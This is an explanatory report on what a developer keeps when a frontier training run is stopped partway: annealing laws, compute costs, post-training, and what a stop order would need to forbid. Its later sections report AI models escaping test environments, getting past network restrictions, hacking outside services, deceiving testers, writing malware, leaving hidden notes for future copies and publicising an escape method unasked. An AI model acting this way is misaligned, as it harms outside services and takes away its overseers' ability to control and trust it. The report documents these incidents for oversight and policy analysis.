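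While the learning rate is constant, $S_2$ is zero, so the loss curve contains no information about $C$. To estimate $C$, the owner of a stopped run needs at least one curve with a falling learning rate, either from an earlier branch of the same run or from smaller models. Tissue and colleagues extended the formula to different model sizes by multiplying the annealing term by $N^{\gamma}$. They used it to predict the loss curve of a model with 1.2 billion weights from smaller ones, but a frontier model may be a thousand times larger.

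Luo and colleagues proposed a more detailed version, the multi-power law:

$$L(t) = L_0 + A\,(S_1(t)+S_W)^{-\alpha} - B\sum_{k=1}^{t}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\Big[1-\big(C\,\eta_k^{-\gamma}S_k(t)+1\big)^{-\beta}\Big]$$

$S_W$ is the sum of the learning rates during warmup, and $S_k(t)$ is the sum from step $k$ to step $t$. Each cut in the rate eventually lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the cut, and the bracketed term rises from zero to one as that reduction takes effect.

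To find the shape of the bracket, Luo and colleagues trained a model for 8,000 steps at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, then cut the rate at once to $9 \times 10^{-5}$. They compared its loss with that of a constant-rate run at the point where the learning rates of both runs had summed to the same total. The gap grew from zero to about 0.09 and then levelled off. A power law matched the gap's slow later growth better than the exponential that $\lambda$ gives in the earlier formula. This is consistent with the LLM-jp-4 experiments, where longer decays kept helping.

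The two formulas differ only modestly in accuracy. After fitting both to three runs, Luo and colleagues predicted the loss under new schedules for models with 25, 100 and 400 million weights. The largest errors were 0.4% to 0.7% with their own formula and 0.5% to 1.0% with the earlier one. They also proved that a similar law holds for a loss made of many bowls like the one in the one-weight example, if the curvatures and noise levels follow power laws. A developer can use either formula to compare annealing schedules before reserving a cluster.

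### What the loss leaves out

A small change in the average loss can accompany a large change in a particular skill. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and fails if any step is wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 12% of these tasks, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36%. If the run stops before that improvement, the model will seem to lack the skill, although it already gets most steps right.

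A model's skills develop unevenly during training. Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint of Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model that another project was still training over the internet. After 1.2 trillion tokens, it scored 76.1% on PIQA, the test about everyday physical tasks, but only 24.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%. Covenant-72B had reached 62.5% on MMLU after slightly fewer tokens, before annealing. The two models differ in size, data and optimizer, so more training might not have been enough for Consilience to catch up. But the gap would have been hard to predict from a general measure of progress.

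Few developers publish scores for several annealed models from one run. The scores for the three early branches of LLM-jp-4 are an exception, but that model is far smaller than a frontier model. For large models, most evidence comes from single checkpoints, often without annealing.

The data developers save for the end makes prediction even harder. In *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025) took a 7-billion-weight model partway through annealing and finished it many times, over 2 to 75 billion tokens. In each run, a tenth of the text came from a source they wanted to test. For medical questions, web pages rewritten by another model were best in short runs, while carefully filtered original pages were better in longer ones. The best data for finishing a stopped run may therefore depend on how long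 the owner can anneal it.

They also separated the effect of knowledge from that of test format. Adding exam-style questions to non-medical Wikipedia articles greatly improved the model's scores on multiple-choice medical questions. The improvement disappeared when they scored the same questions by the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the text. This makes it more likely that Covenant-72B's gain on MMLU during annealing came largely from practice with the format. An owner who tests a raw checkpoint with multiple-choice questions could badly underestimate its knowledge.

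### The cost of finishing

Suppose the run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP stops at half, with $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ spent. Annealing for 10% of that takes $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. NVIDIA's H100 chip can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second in the two-byte formats common in training, and large runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. The time is then

$$\frac{2.5 \times 10^{25}}{100{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 0.989 \times 10^{15}} \approx 630{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

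or about a week on 100,000 chips. The table gives the same calculation for other lengths.

| Annealing, as a share of computing spent | FLOP | On 100,000 H100s | On 10,000 H100s | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (a fifth of the finished run) | $6.3 \times 10^{25}$ | 18 days | 6 months | 44 million |
| 10% | $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ | 7 days | 10 weeks | 18 million |
| 3% | $7.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 2 days | 3 weeks | 5 million |
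| 1.3% | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 23 hours | 10 days | 2.3 million |

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the cost ranges from about $5 million to $88 million. Completing the second half of the run would take 73 days on 100,000 chips and cost about $350 million.

The 1.3% row uses the proportion from Covenant-72B, whose annealing took roughly 32 hours (90 rounds of about 21 minutes each). At most 20 participants took part at a time, each with at least eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. Covenant-72B had already been through a long cosine decay before annealing, so 1.3% may be too little for a raw checkpoint. The 3% row is closer to LLM-jp-4's third branch, which started from the peak learning rate.

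A much smaller cluster could finish the job, but it would take longer. On 1,000 H100s, the 1.3% version would take about three months and the 10% version two years. Memory limits how small the cluster can be. At 12 bytes per weight, the optimizer state and high-precision weights of a 2-trillion-weight model take up about 24 TB, which would fill the memory of 300 H100s before any training began.

New data can add to the cost. Ostapenko and colleagues estimate that generating 100 billion tokens of synthetic text with a 70-billion-weight model could cost $500,000 to $1 million or more. Their listed assumptions work out to about $26,000, though chips usually run well below full speed when generating text. Even the higher figure is small compared with the cost of annealing a frontier model.

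## What remains if the run is stopped during reinforcement learning?

A run that stops during reinforcement learning leaves a model that works as it is. Pretraining is complete by then, including any annealing, and the model has usually learned to follow instructions as well. Its owner loses only the remaining reinforcement learning. According to the fitted curve for the longest run in one large public study, stopping halfway would have kept about 95% of the improvement. OpenAI interrupted its reinforcement learning twice in 2026 and resumed frontier training within weeks both times.

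### A model that is already working

Researchers call the model at this stage a policy because it decides what to do when given a task. Reinforcement learning needs fresh attempts from the current policy, so the unfinished model works on tasks throughout the run. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) typically used 80 processors to train a model on mathematics problems. Sixty-four ran the latest version of the model and collected its answers, and only 16 updated the weights. After an update, the 16 sent the new weights to the other 64, which switched to them even in the middle of an answer.

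Annealing also matters less here. Khatri and colleagues raised the learning rate to $5 \times 10^{-7}$ over the first 100 steps and then kept it constant. They tested the model every 100 steps without lowering the rate first. The peak rate in the K2-Horizon flagship's pretraining was 280 times higher. The models are too different for an exact comparison, but the lower rate should leave much less jitter for annealing to remove. A short decay at the end might still help a little, and other developers may use a different schedule.

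Models start reinforcement learning in different states. Khatri and colleagues first fine-tuned theirs on 32 billion tokens of worked reasoning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes several that went straight from base model to reinforcement learning. A checkpoint from early in such a run would still behave much like a base model. The K2-Horizon flagship went through reinforcement learning as five separate specialists before its supervised fine-tuning, so stopping partway through would have left no general assistant.

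Resuming a reinforcement learning run exactly can require records that pretraining doesn't have. In ScaleRL, the recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend, the program permanently drops a problem once the model solves it in at least 90% of attempts. Without the record of past attempts, a resumed run would waste some computing on easy problems it had already dropped, but the model would be intact.

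### How much a halfway stop loses

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing recipes (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Their main measure was the pass rate, the share of correct answers when the model tried each of 1,000 held-out problems 16 times. They found that it follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

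$C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, and $A$ is its ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. The fits usually leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises quickly and less predictably.

The longest run trained a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 steps. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest and put the ceiling at 0.645. A power law, the kind of curve that works for pretraining, did badly on the same data. It predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem.

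The table, calculated from the published constants, gives the share of the full run's improvement that the model would have kept if the run had stopped at each point. Scout is a larger model from Meta's Llama 4 family.

| Share of the run completed | 8B model, 16,000 GPU-hours | 8B model, 100,000 GPU-hours, larger batches | Scout, 50,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 73% | 82% | 87% |
| 50% | 93% | 95% | 97% |
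| 75% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

In the 100,000-hour run, the second half added at most 3 percentage points to the pass rate. This upper limit holds for any starting value, because the pass rate can't start below zero.

These runs did well because they were long compared with $C_{\text{mid}}$. When Khatri and colleagues let the model write answers of up to 32,000 tokens, progress was slower and $C_{\text{mid}}$ rose from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours. A run with that recipe, planned for 16,000 GPU-hours and stopped at 8,000, would have kept only 52% of the improvement. The loss from stopping a run therefore depends on how close it was to its ceiling, which outsiders don't know for frontier runs.

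Many runs may never get close. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most developers with limited computing can afford. Several groups therefore use a simpler law for the part before it:

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}} \log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $R_0$ is the pass rate at a reference amount of compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$. Each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score, so a run stopped halfway misses the gain from one doubling. If the full run would have covered five doublings from $C_{\text{ref}}$, that is a fifth of the improvement. Both laws fitted the data very well in the range used for fitting. They also reliably predicted mathematics and average scores at up to twice that compute, but coding and planning were less predictable.

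Early results can also be a poor guide to which recipe will do best in a long run. After 5,000 GPU-hours, the fitted curve for a batch size of 768 has reached 79% of its possible gain, while the curve for 2,048 has reached only 21%, although its ceiling is higher (0.645 against 0.610). A developer planning a long run would sensibly choose the larger batch size, but if the run stopped early, the model would be weaker than one trained with the smaller batch size.

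These results all concern problems with answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics, and the scores come from problems of the same type as the training set. Khatri and colleagues leave training on tasks with many rounds of interaction to future work. This gap is important because OpenAI's trouble in 2026 came from agents that used tools.

The amount of computing used for reinforcement learning has grown. Khatri and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model that used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of the computing used for its pretraining. They also report that computing for reinforcement learning increased more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3. Stopping a run late in pretraining used to leave almost the same amount of computing unused as stopping it late in reinforcement learning, but this may no longer be true.

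### The newest checkpoint may not be the best

Reinforcement learning is less stable than it looks from the smooth curves. Khatri and colleagues found that many runs failed when too many answers were cut off at the length limit. Once the share of cut-off answers reached 10% to 15%, performance typically fell and didn't recover on its own. Their starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a version of DeepSeek's recipe after about 6,000.

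Going back to an earlier checkpoint doesn't always save the run. Several runs using the training method GSPO suddenly got worse partway through. Restarting from a stable checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model, but Scout kept failing even after several restarts. The stable checkpoints were still usable models, so the owner of such a run would lose only the further improvement.

The pass rate during training can also be misleading. In runs with small batches, it kept rising on held-out training problems after scores on separate benchmarks had stopped improving. The owner of a stopped run should therefore test several checkpoints on tasks outside the training set, as after a stop in pretraining, and check whether the share of unfinished answers is rising.

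### Releasing one checkpoint and training on

Olmo 3 Think 32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, was good enough to release before its reinforcement learning had reached its limit. Ettinger and colleagues later released Olmo 3.1 Think 32B to show that longer reinforcement learning improves performance. Their December 2025 report covers both models.

Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, against 70.9% for Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size from Alibaba. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, it scored 68.1% against 37.3%. It did worse on coding problems from LiveCodeBench (83.3% against 90.2%) and on MMLU (86.4% against 88.8%). These scores are from after the longer training, so the earlier version could have scored lower. But the developers considered that version worth publishing, which is reasonable evidence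 that it was usable.

A stop during reinforcement learning would also come late in the project. Training and evaluating the first 32B Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 H100s. The base model took 47 of those days, and all of post-training, including repeated runs to find good settings, took the other nine. By the start of post-training, 84% of the time had already passed.

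Outsiders also sometimes get to compare two checkpoints of a frontier model. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack. The earlier checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. The earlier checkpoint was therefore already a capable agent, although the later one did better.

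The comparison is weaker evidence of how much extra training adds. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The scores also don't show which kind of training the later checkpoint received after the earlier one, so they can't place Mythos Preview on a curve like the one above.

### The pauses of July and August 2026

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service that its training depended on, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

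OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes what followed. The company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could restart. Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment stopped for two weeks, and the largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold for longer.

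Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to check the new safeguards, and OpenAI later wrote that the pause "did not halt all research". A second restriction began on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

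OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The earlier two-week pause had covered part of Astra's own training. This delayed the model, but by 1 September OpenAI was preparing to release it and considered it much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding and exploiting software flaws.

OpenAI did not disclose in either post how far the paused runs had got, how much computing they had used or which checkpoints it kept. It is unclear whether the largest run had begun, because OpenAI called it "planned" on 18 August but wrote on 1 September that it had "restarted" the run. If the run had begun, OpenAI presumably continued from a checkpoint, but otherwise the run had no checkpoints and the hold only delayed its start.

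Such interruptions may become routine. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Anthropic's measures from the same summer were narrower, as far as is known. In a 31 August post, the company described pausing its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks with their tools and scoring. A run can use many environments, so removing some doesn't necessarily stop it.

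*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, gives a slightly different account, describing a freeze on the configuration of some environments and a suspension of non-essential training after Claude models had escaped from test environments run by outside partners. It does not report which runs were affected or what Anthropic did with their checkpoints.

### The run that OpenAI did not resume

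On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past restrictions on its network access. OpenAI stopped the run and then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

Inference means running a model without changing its weights. OpenAI had good reason to include it in the pause, because a model at this stage can act as soon as someone gives it tools, even if its weights are no longer being updated. 北京商报 reported that the pause did not affect ChatGPT or the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models.

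Most of the work soon resumed. OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments and repaired the weaknesses they found. It also barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

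OpenAI ended the run that caused the pause, while the other runs were only paused. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), a report on the Indian news site India.com, the company said it would not resume training the model involved, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour.

The accounts differ on what OpenAI gave up. India.com reports that OpenAI decided not to train that particular model any further. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI decided not to restart that run and would begin a new one with more measures to keep the model from straying from its task. Under the first account, OpenAI would not build on those weights again, while the second would allow a new run to start from an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

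Either way, the loss may have been small, because a new run could start from the model as it was before reinforcement learning and keep all of the pretraining. In the statements that these outlets quoted, OpenAI has not said where the new run would start, how long the old one had lasted or whether the company deleted any checkpoints. The stopped model could search for information and use tools, so the decision not to continue with it reflects distrust of the model more than any technical defect in the checkpoint.

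Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. If so, it kept the most expensive part of the work, and a later model could come from the same pretraining. It is not publicly known what happened to the checkpoints from post-training.

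## What must be added before the model can be deployed?

A developer who stops pretraining and then anneals or merges a checkpoint has a base model that handles only short texts and has had no training in how to behave. To turn it into a product, the developer needs to extend its context, give it instruction tuning, safety training and usually reinforcement learning, and then test it. Going by published examples, instruction tuning would occupy a frontier cluster for only a day or two. Reinforcement learning can take a few days, or it can take as much computing as pretraining.

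### Context extension

Pretraining uses fairly short stretches of text because long ones take more compute to process. LLM-jp-4 was trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens and Trinity Large on sequences of 8,192. Both lengths are too short for a long report or for an agent working through a large codebase.

Liu and colleagues extended the context from 4,096 tokens to 16,384 and then to 65,536, with 25,000 steps at each new length. They put fewer sequences in each batch as the sequences grew, so every step still covered 8.4 million tokens. Sirovatka and colleagues found no benefit from gradual increases and trained Trinity Large directly at 256,000 tokens.

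To check the result, the team hid pieces of information in long texts and asked the models to retrieve them. Trinity Large scored 0.994 at 256,000 tokens and 0.976 at 512,000, a length it had never trained on, but only 0.42 at a million. Trinity Nano, with 6 billion weights, needed more attempts. Its score at 128,000 tokens was 0.38 after training at that length, 0.548 after training at twice that length, and 0.864 after the team improved the data and settings. Retrieval is a limited test, because a model can find a sentence in a long document without being able to reason about the whole.

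Longer sequences raise the computing per token because each token attends to the text before it:

$$\text{FLOP per token} \approx 6N + 6\,\ell\,d\,n$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $\ell$ the number of layers, $d$ their width and $n$ the sequence length. In the 8-billion-weight LLM-jp-4 model, the second term is 6% of the first at 4,096 tokens and equal to it at 65,536. Context extension therefore took about 6% as much compute as pretraining, although it used only 4% as many tokens. Trinity Large's context-extension dataset had 117 billion tokens, or 0.7% of its pretraining total. Most of the model's layers attend only to the previous 4,096 tokens, which keeps the second term small.

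Liu and colleagues also lowered the learning rate to zero during the 65,536-token stage. The owner of a stopped run could do the same to anneal the model and extend its context in one phase.

### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning uses special markers to separate the turns of each example conversation. The vocabulary is fixed before pretraining, so the developer has to leave room in it for these markers. Liu and colleagues reserved 344 places in theirs for markers they might need later.

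The examples can teach more than conversation. Much of Trinity Large's coding data consisted of recorded sessions in which an agent edited files, called tools and ran tests, so the model could learn these steps before any reinforcement learning.

After fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. They then released LLM-jp-4 without reinforcement learning, so a developer with an unfinished run could also skip that step if a competent assistant is enough.

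Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the model has to write its own attempts. The table gives published examples. The last column applies each share to the earlier example of a frontier run stopped halfway, after $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, or 73 days on 100,000 H100 chips.

| Stage | Published example | Share of pretraining | Time for the stopped run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context extension | Trinity Large, 117B tokens | 0.7% of tokens | 0.5 days |
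| Context extension | LLM-jp-4 8B, 420B tokens | 6% of computing | 4.5 days |
| Supervised fine-tuning | K2-Horizon flagship, 330B tokens | 2.2% of tokens | 1.6 days |
| Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 100,000 GPU-hours | 3.75% of computing | 2.7 days |
| Reinforcement learning | Grok 4 | about 100% of computing | 73 days |

The Grok 4 row is a rough indication based on xAI's July 2025 announcement, which describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". The times are optimistic, because chips usually run well below full speed when they generate text and developers repeat runs to find good settings. On the other hand, a company that has recently released another model can reuse most of its conversations, tasks and scoring programs.

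### Does the model need annealing first?

Fine-tuning changes the weights again, so the best base model doesn't always make the best assistant. Liu and colleagues saw this when they chose data for mid-training. They trained copies of their 8-billion-weight model on 16 combinations of datasets and tested each copy before and after the same fine-tuning. One collection of science and mathematics data clearly raised scores on a benchmark suite before fine-tuning, but the benefit disappeared afterwards.

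Annealing could fail to carry over for a similar reason. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate how much a model forgets during fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta$, the loss on pretraining text rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature in the direction of the movement, like $h$ in the one-weight example. Curvature rises during annealing, so the same movement does more damage to an annealed model.

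Suppose annealing lowers the loss by $g$ and multiplies the curvature by $c$. If fine-tuning moves both models equally far, the annealed one stays ahead on pretraining text only when

$$g > (c-1)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

with $\kappa$ measured before annealing. Light fine-tuning leaves the annealed model ahead, while heavy fine-tuning can put the raw one in front.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues observed such a reversal in models with 1 and 8 billion weights (*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026). They trained some models at a constant learning rate and others with WSD, cosine or linear schedules. They then fine-tuned all of them on the same instruction data and searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each. The table compares the constant-rate model with the best annealed model on each measure, with test differences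 in points.

| Training before fine-tuning | Weights | Loss | Tests before fine-tuning | Tests after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1B | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| Pretraining | 8B | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| Pretraining and mid-training | 1B | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Pretraining and mid-training | 8B | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| Pretraining on 2T tokens | 1B | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
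| The same, then 500B tokens of mid-training | 1B | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The constant-rate model was worse on every measure before fine-tuning but better in every case afterward. In one comparison, which closely resembles the choice facing the owner of a stopped run, two 8-billion-weight models had the same constant-rate pretraining, but only one was annealed during mid-training. After fine-tuning, the annealed model scored 2.5 points lower. In the 1-billion-weight pair, the annealed model scored 0.8 points lower.

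Curvature is a plausible cause. In the 1-billion-weight models, average curvature was two to three times as high after annealing. Given the loss gap of 0.071 at that size, the inequality above implies that the raw and annealed models break even when fine-tuning raises the raw model's loss on pretraining text by 0.036 to 0.071. This estimate is rough because the average curvature can differ from the curvature in the direction that fine-tuning takes. Yano and colleagues also found that schedules with higher curvature tended to produce lower scores after fine-tuning (correlation −0.71), but they compared only seven schedules.

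Another, simpler reason may be that fine-tuning often ends by lowering the learning rate, which partly duplicates annealing the checkpoint beforehand. When fine-tuning Trinity Large, Sirovatka and colleagues raised the rate to a tenth of the pretraining peak and then lowered it to zero. Such a schedule removes much of a raw checkpoint's jitter even without earlier annealing.

Less pretraining may even produce a better model after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the public training run of OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion weights. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on science questions. Its performance matched that of checkpoints from only 1.5 trillion tokens.

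The learning rate also differed between those checkpoints, so annealing could explain some of the decline. To rule this out, Springer and colleagues trained smaller models of 15 to 90 million weights for various lengths and annealed each one's learning rate to zero. The longer a model had trained, the more it forgot when they fine-tuned it at a given learning rate or added random noise to its weights.

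A frontier run stopped early probably gains nothing from this. OLMo-1B had trained on about 3,000 tokens per weight by the end, and Springer and colleagues saw no decline in a 7-billion-weight model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per weight. The K2-Horizon flagship finished pretraining at about 40 tokens per weight, and the frontier example would stop at about 10.

The same concern applies to Watts and colleagues' results on annealing length. For a 60-million-weight model trained on 192 billion tokens, annealing over 20% of the run gave the lowest base loss, while annealing over 5% gave the best combination of learning new code data and remembering the old text. But the model was trained on 3,200 tokens per weight, and 5% was the shortest annealing phase tested, so the experiment doesn't show that skipping annealing is better.

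Watts and colleagues also tested a way to anneal while keeping the curvature low. Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, first moves the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the loss. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights, which steers training away from places where small movements raise the loss sharply. Each step takes about twice as much compute, but the developer needs SAM only at the end of training. They used SAM for 50 billion tokens on a 1-billion-weight OLMo model that had already trained on 4 trillion. This reduced forgetting after mathematics fine-tuning by 31% and the damage from storing the weights at 4 bits each by 40%. Developers compress models this way to make them cheaper to run.

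In the WSM experiment by Tian and colleagues, the merged model scored 1.3 points higher than the annealed one before fine-tuning and 1.2 points higher on a different set of tests afterward, so there is no sign that it adapted better. They did not report fine-tuning a raw checkpoint, so their result supports merging but doesn't show whether the noise needs to be removed at all.

On this evidence, annealing is optional for a model that is going straight into instruction tuning. Skipping it raised scores by about a point in models with at most 8 billion weights, which is weak evidence that it would improve a frontier assistant but better evidence that it would do little harm. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that the owner can try it on raw, merged and annealed copies and keep the best. However, all four studies tested supervised training, and prolonged reinforcement learning could produce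 a different ranking. Annealing or merging is still worth doing if people will use the base model directly.

### Safety training and testing

Pretraining doesn't teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers mostly teach this during post-training. The fine-tuning data for LLM-jp-4, for example, includes AnswerCarefully, a Japanese collection of risky questions with suitable answers. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining has had no such training, and one from the middle of post-training may have had only part of it.

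The best-known example of partial training is an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic gave to Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Anthropic described the results in the model's system card in May 2025. When deception helped the snapshot reach a goal, it deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even within Anthropic. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading malware, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

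Anthropic said the snapshot behaved this way largely because it was too willing to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The company had prepared fine-tuning data to prevent this but had accidentally left it out of training. It had largely fixed the fault by release, and in its tests the final model was about as prone to deception as other widely used models. Apollo assessed only the early snapshot, so the evidence for the improvement comes from Anthropic.

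The most serious incidents in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview involved earlier versions of the model, which had not yet received some of the company's most effective safety training. In one test, a researcher asked an earlier version to break out of a restricted environment and send a message. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

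These snapshots had finished pretraining and could already work as agents. A model stopped halfway through pretraining would be less capable and could do less damage at first. The danger grows if its owner quickly adds instruction tuning and reinforcement learning but leaves safety training for later, because the model gains the snapshots' abilities without the corrections later made to them. The missing dataset suggests that such a fault can be hard to notice without testing, even if it is easy to correct. Safety results from an earlier model, or from another checkpoint of the same run, cannot replace tests of the version people will use.

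### Uses that need no release

A company can get much of the value of an unfinished model without selling access to it. For internal research, the model still needs instruction tuning and usually training on long contexts and tool use. It doesn't need a public product, but it needs safeguards because staff may give it access to code and machines. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing wide internal use of an early version of Mythos Preview, and said this was its first such review.

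The model can also prepare data for its successor. Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to grade 450,000 web pages for educational value. They trained a small classifier on the grades and ran it over 24.5 billion documents, which took about a day and a half on 128 chips. They also used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to select and rewrite mathematical web pages, which produced 67 billion tokens.

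They avoided Meta's Llama 3 for this work because its licence sets conditions on models trained with its output. A developer using its own stopped model avoids that problem, but generating text with a very large model takes a lot of compute. At about two operations per weight per token, a model with 2 trillion weights would need $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, nearly as much as the fine-tuning in the table above. Using the model to grade a sample, then training a small classifier on the grades, would take much less compute.

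The weights themselves can be the starting point for another run, as in the K2 Team's restart and the transplant into Solar Open 2.

An unfinished model can also teach a smaller one while its own training continues. In April 2025, Meta announced that it had done this with Llama 4 Behemoth, which had nearly 2 trillion weights and was still in training. Its student was Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion. The method, distillation, has the student learn from the teacher's probabilities as well as from the text. In its standard form, the loss for one token is

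$$-\sum_v \big[(1-a)\,y_v + a\,q_v\big]\log p_v$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary. Here $y_v$ is 1 for the token that came next in the text and 0 for all others, $q_v$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$, and $p_v$ is the student's. The text gives the student one right answer, while the teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens were plausible. The number $a$ sets the balance between the text and the teacher's probabilities, and Meta varied it during training.

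A teacher model computes these probabilities anyway while it trains, so Meta could reuse them wherever both models trained on the same text. It had to run Behemoth separately only for Maverick's additional data. Meta also published test scores for an instruction-tuned version of Behemoth, so the model had been through at least some post-training by then. We can therefore infer less from this case about a raw checkpoint from the middle of pretraining.

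Meta released Maverick on the day it described Behemoth as unfinished. The next month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth's release.

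## What would an order to stop a run have to forbid?

An order that stops only the current training job would leave the owner free to anneal the unfinished model, average its checkpoints, fine-tune it and run it. To keep the model out of use, an order would have to forbid all four and probably take the files away from the owner too. Averaging and running need so little hardware that an inspector could easily miss them. The best-known American proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, mainly concerns running models, not training them, and would require the owner to keep the weights.

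### Six orders for one half-finished run

Suppose again that the frontier run with 2 trillion weights stops after $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, half of its planned compute, with the learning rate still at its peak. The owner has several milestone checkpoints and a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips. Each order in the table forbids one more thing than the order above it.

| The order also forbids | What the owner can still do |
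|---|---|
| The current training job | Start a new job and anneal a copy in about a week |
| Any further pretraining, annealing included | Average checkpoints on one server within hours, then fine-tune and run the result |
| Averaging and post-training | Run the raw base model with worked examples in the prompt |
| Running the model | Keep the files and wait |
| Holding the files, which go to a third party under seal | Use the data, code and logs, and get the files back if the order ends |
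| Keeping the files at all | Repeat the first half, at a cost of about 73 days and $350 million |

An order that only stops the job does very little. A job is one computation with one schedule, so annealing a checkpoint would be a new job that the order doesn't cover. The order has to specify the weights it applies to and include every copy of them.

Bans on further training need careful wording too. Developers often fine-tune a large model through an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that they train while the original weights stay fixed. For a weight matrix $W$, the model then uses

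$$W' = W + BA$$

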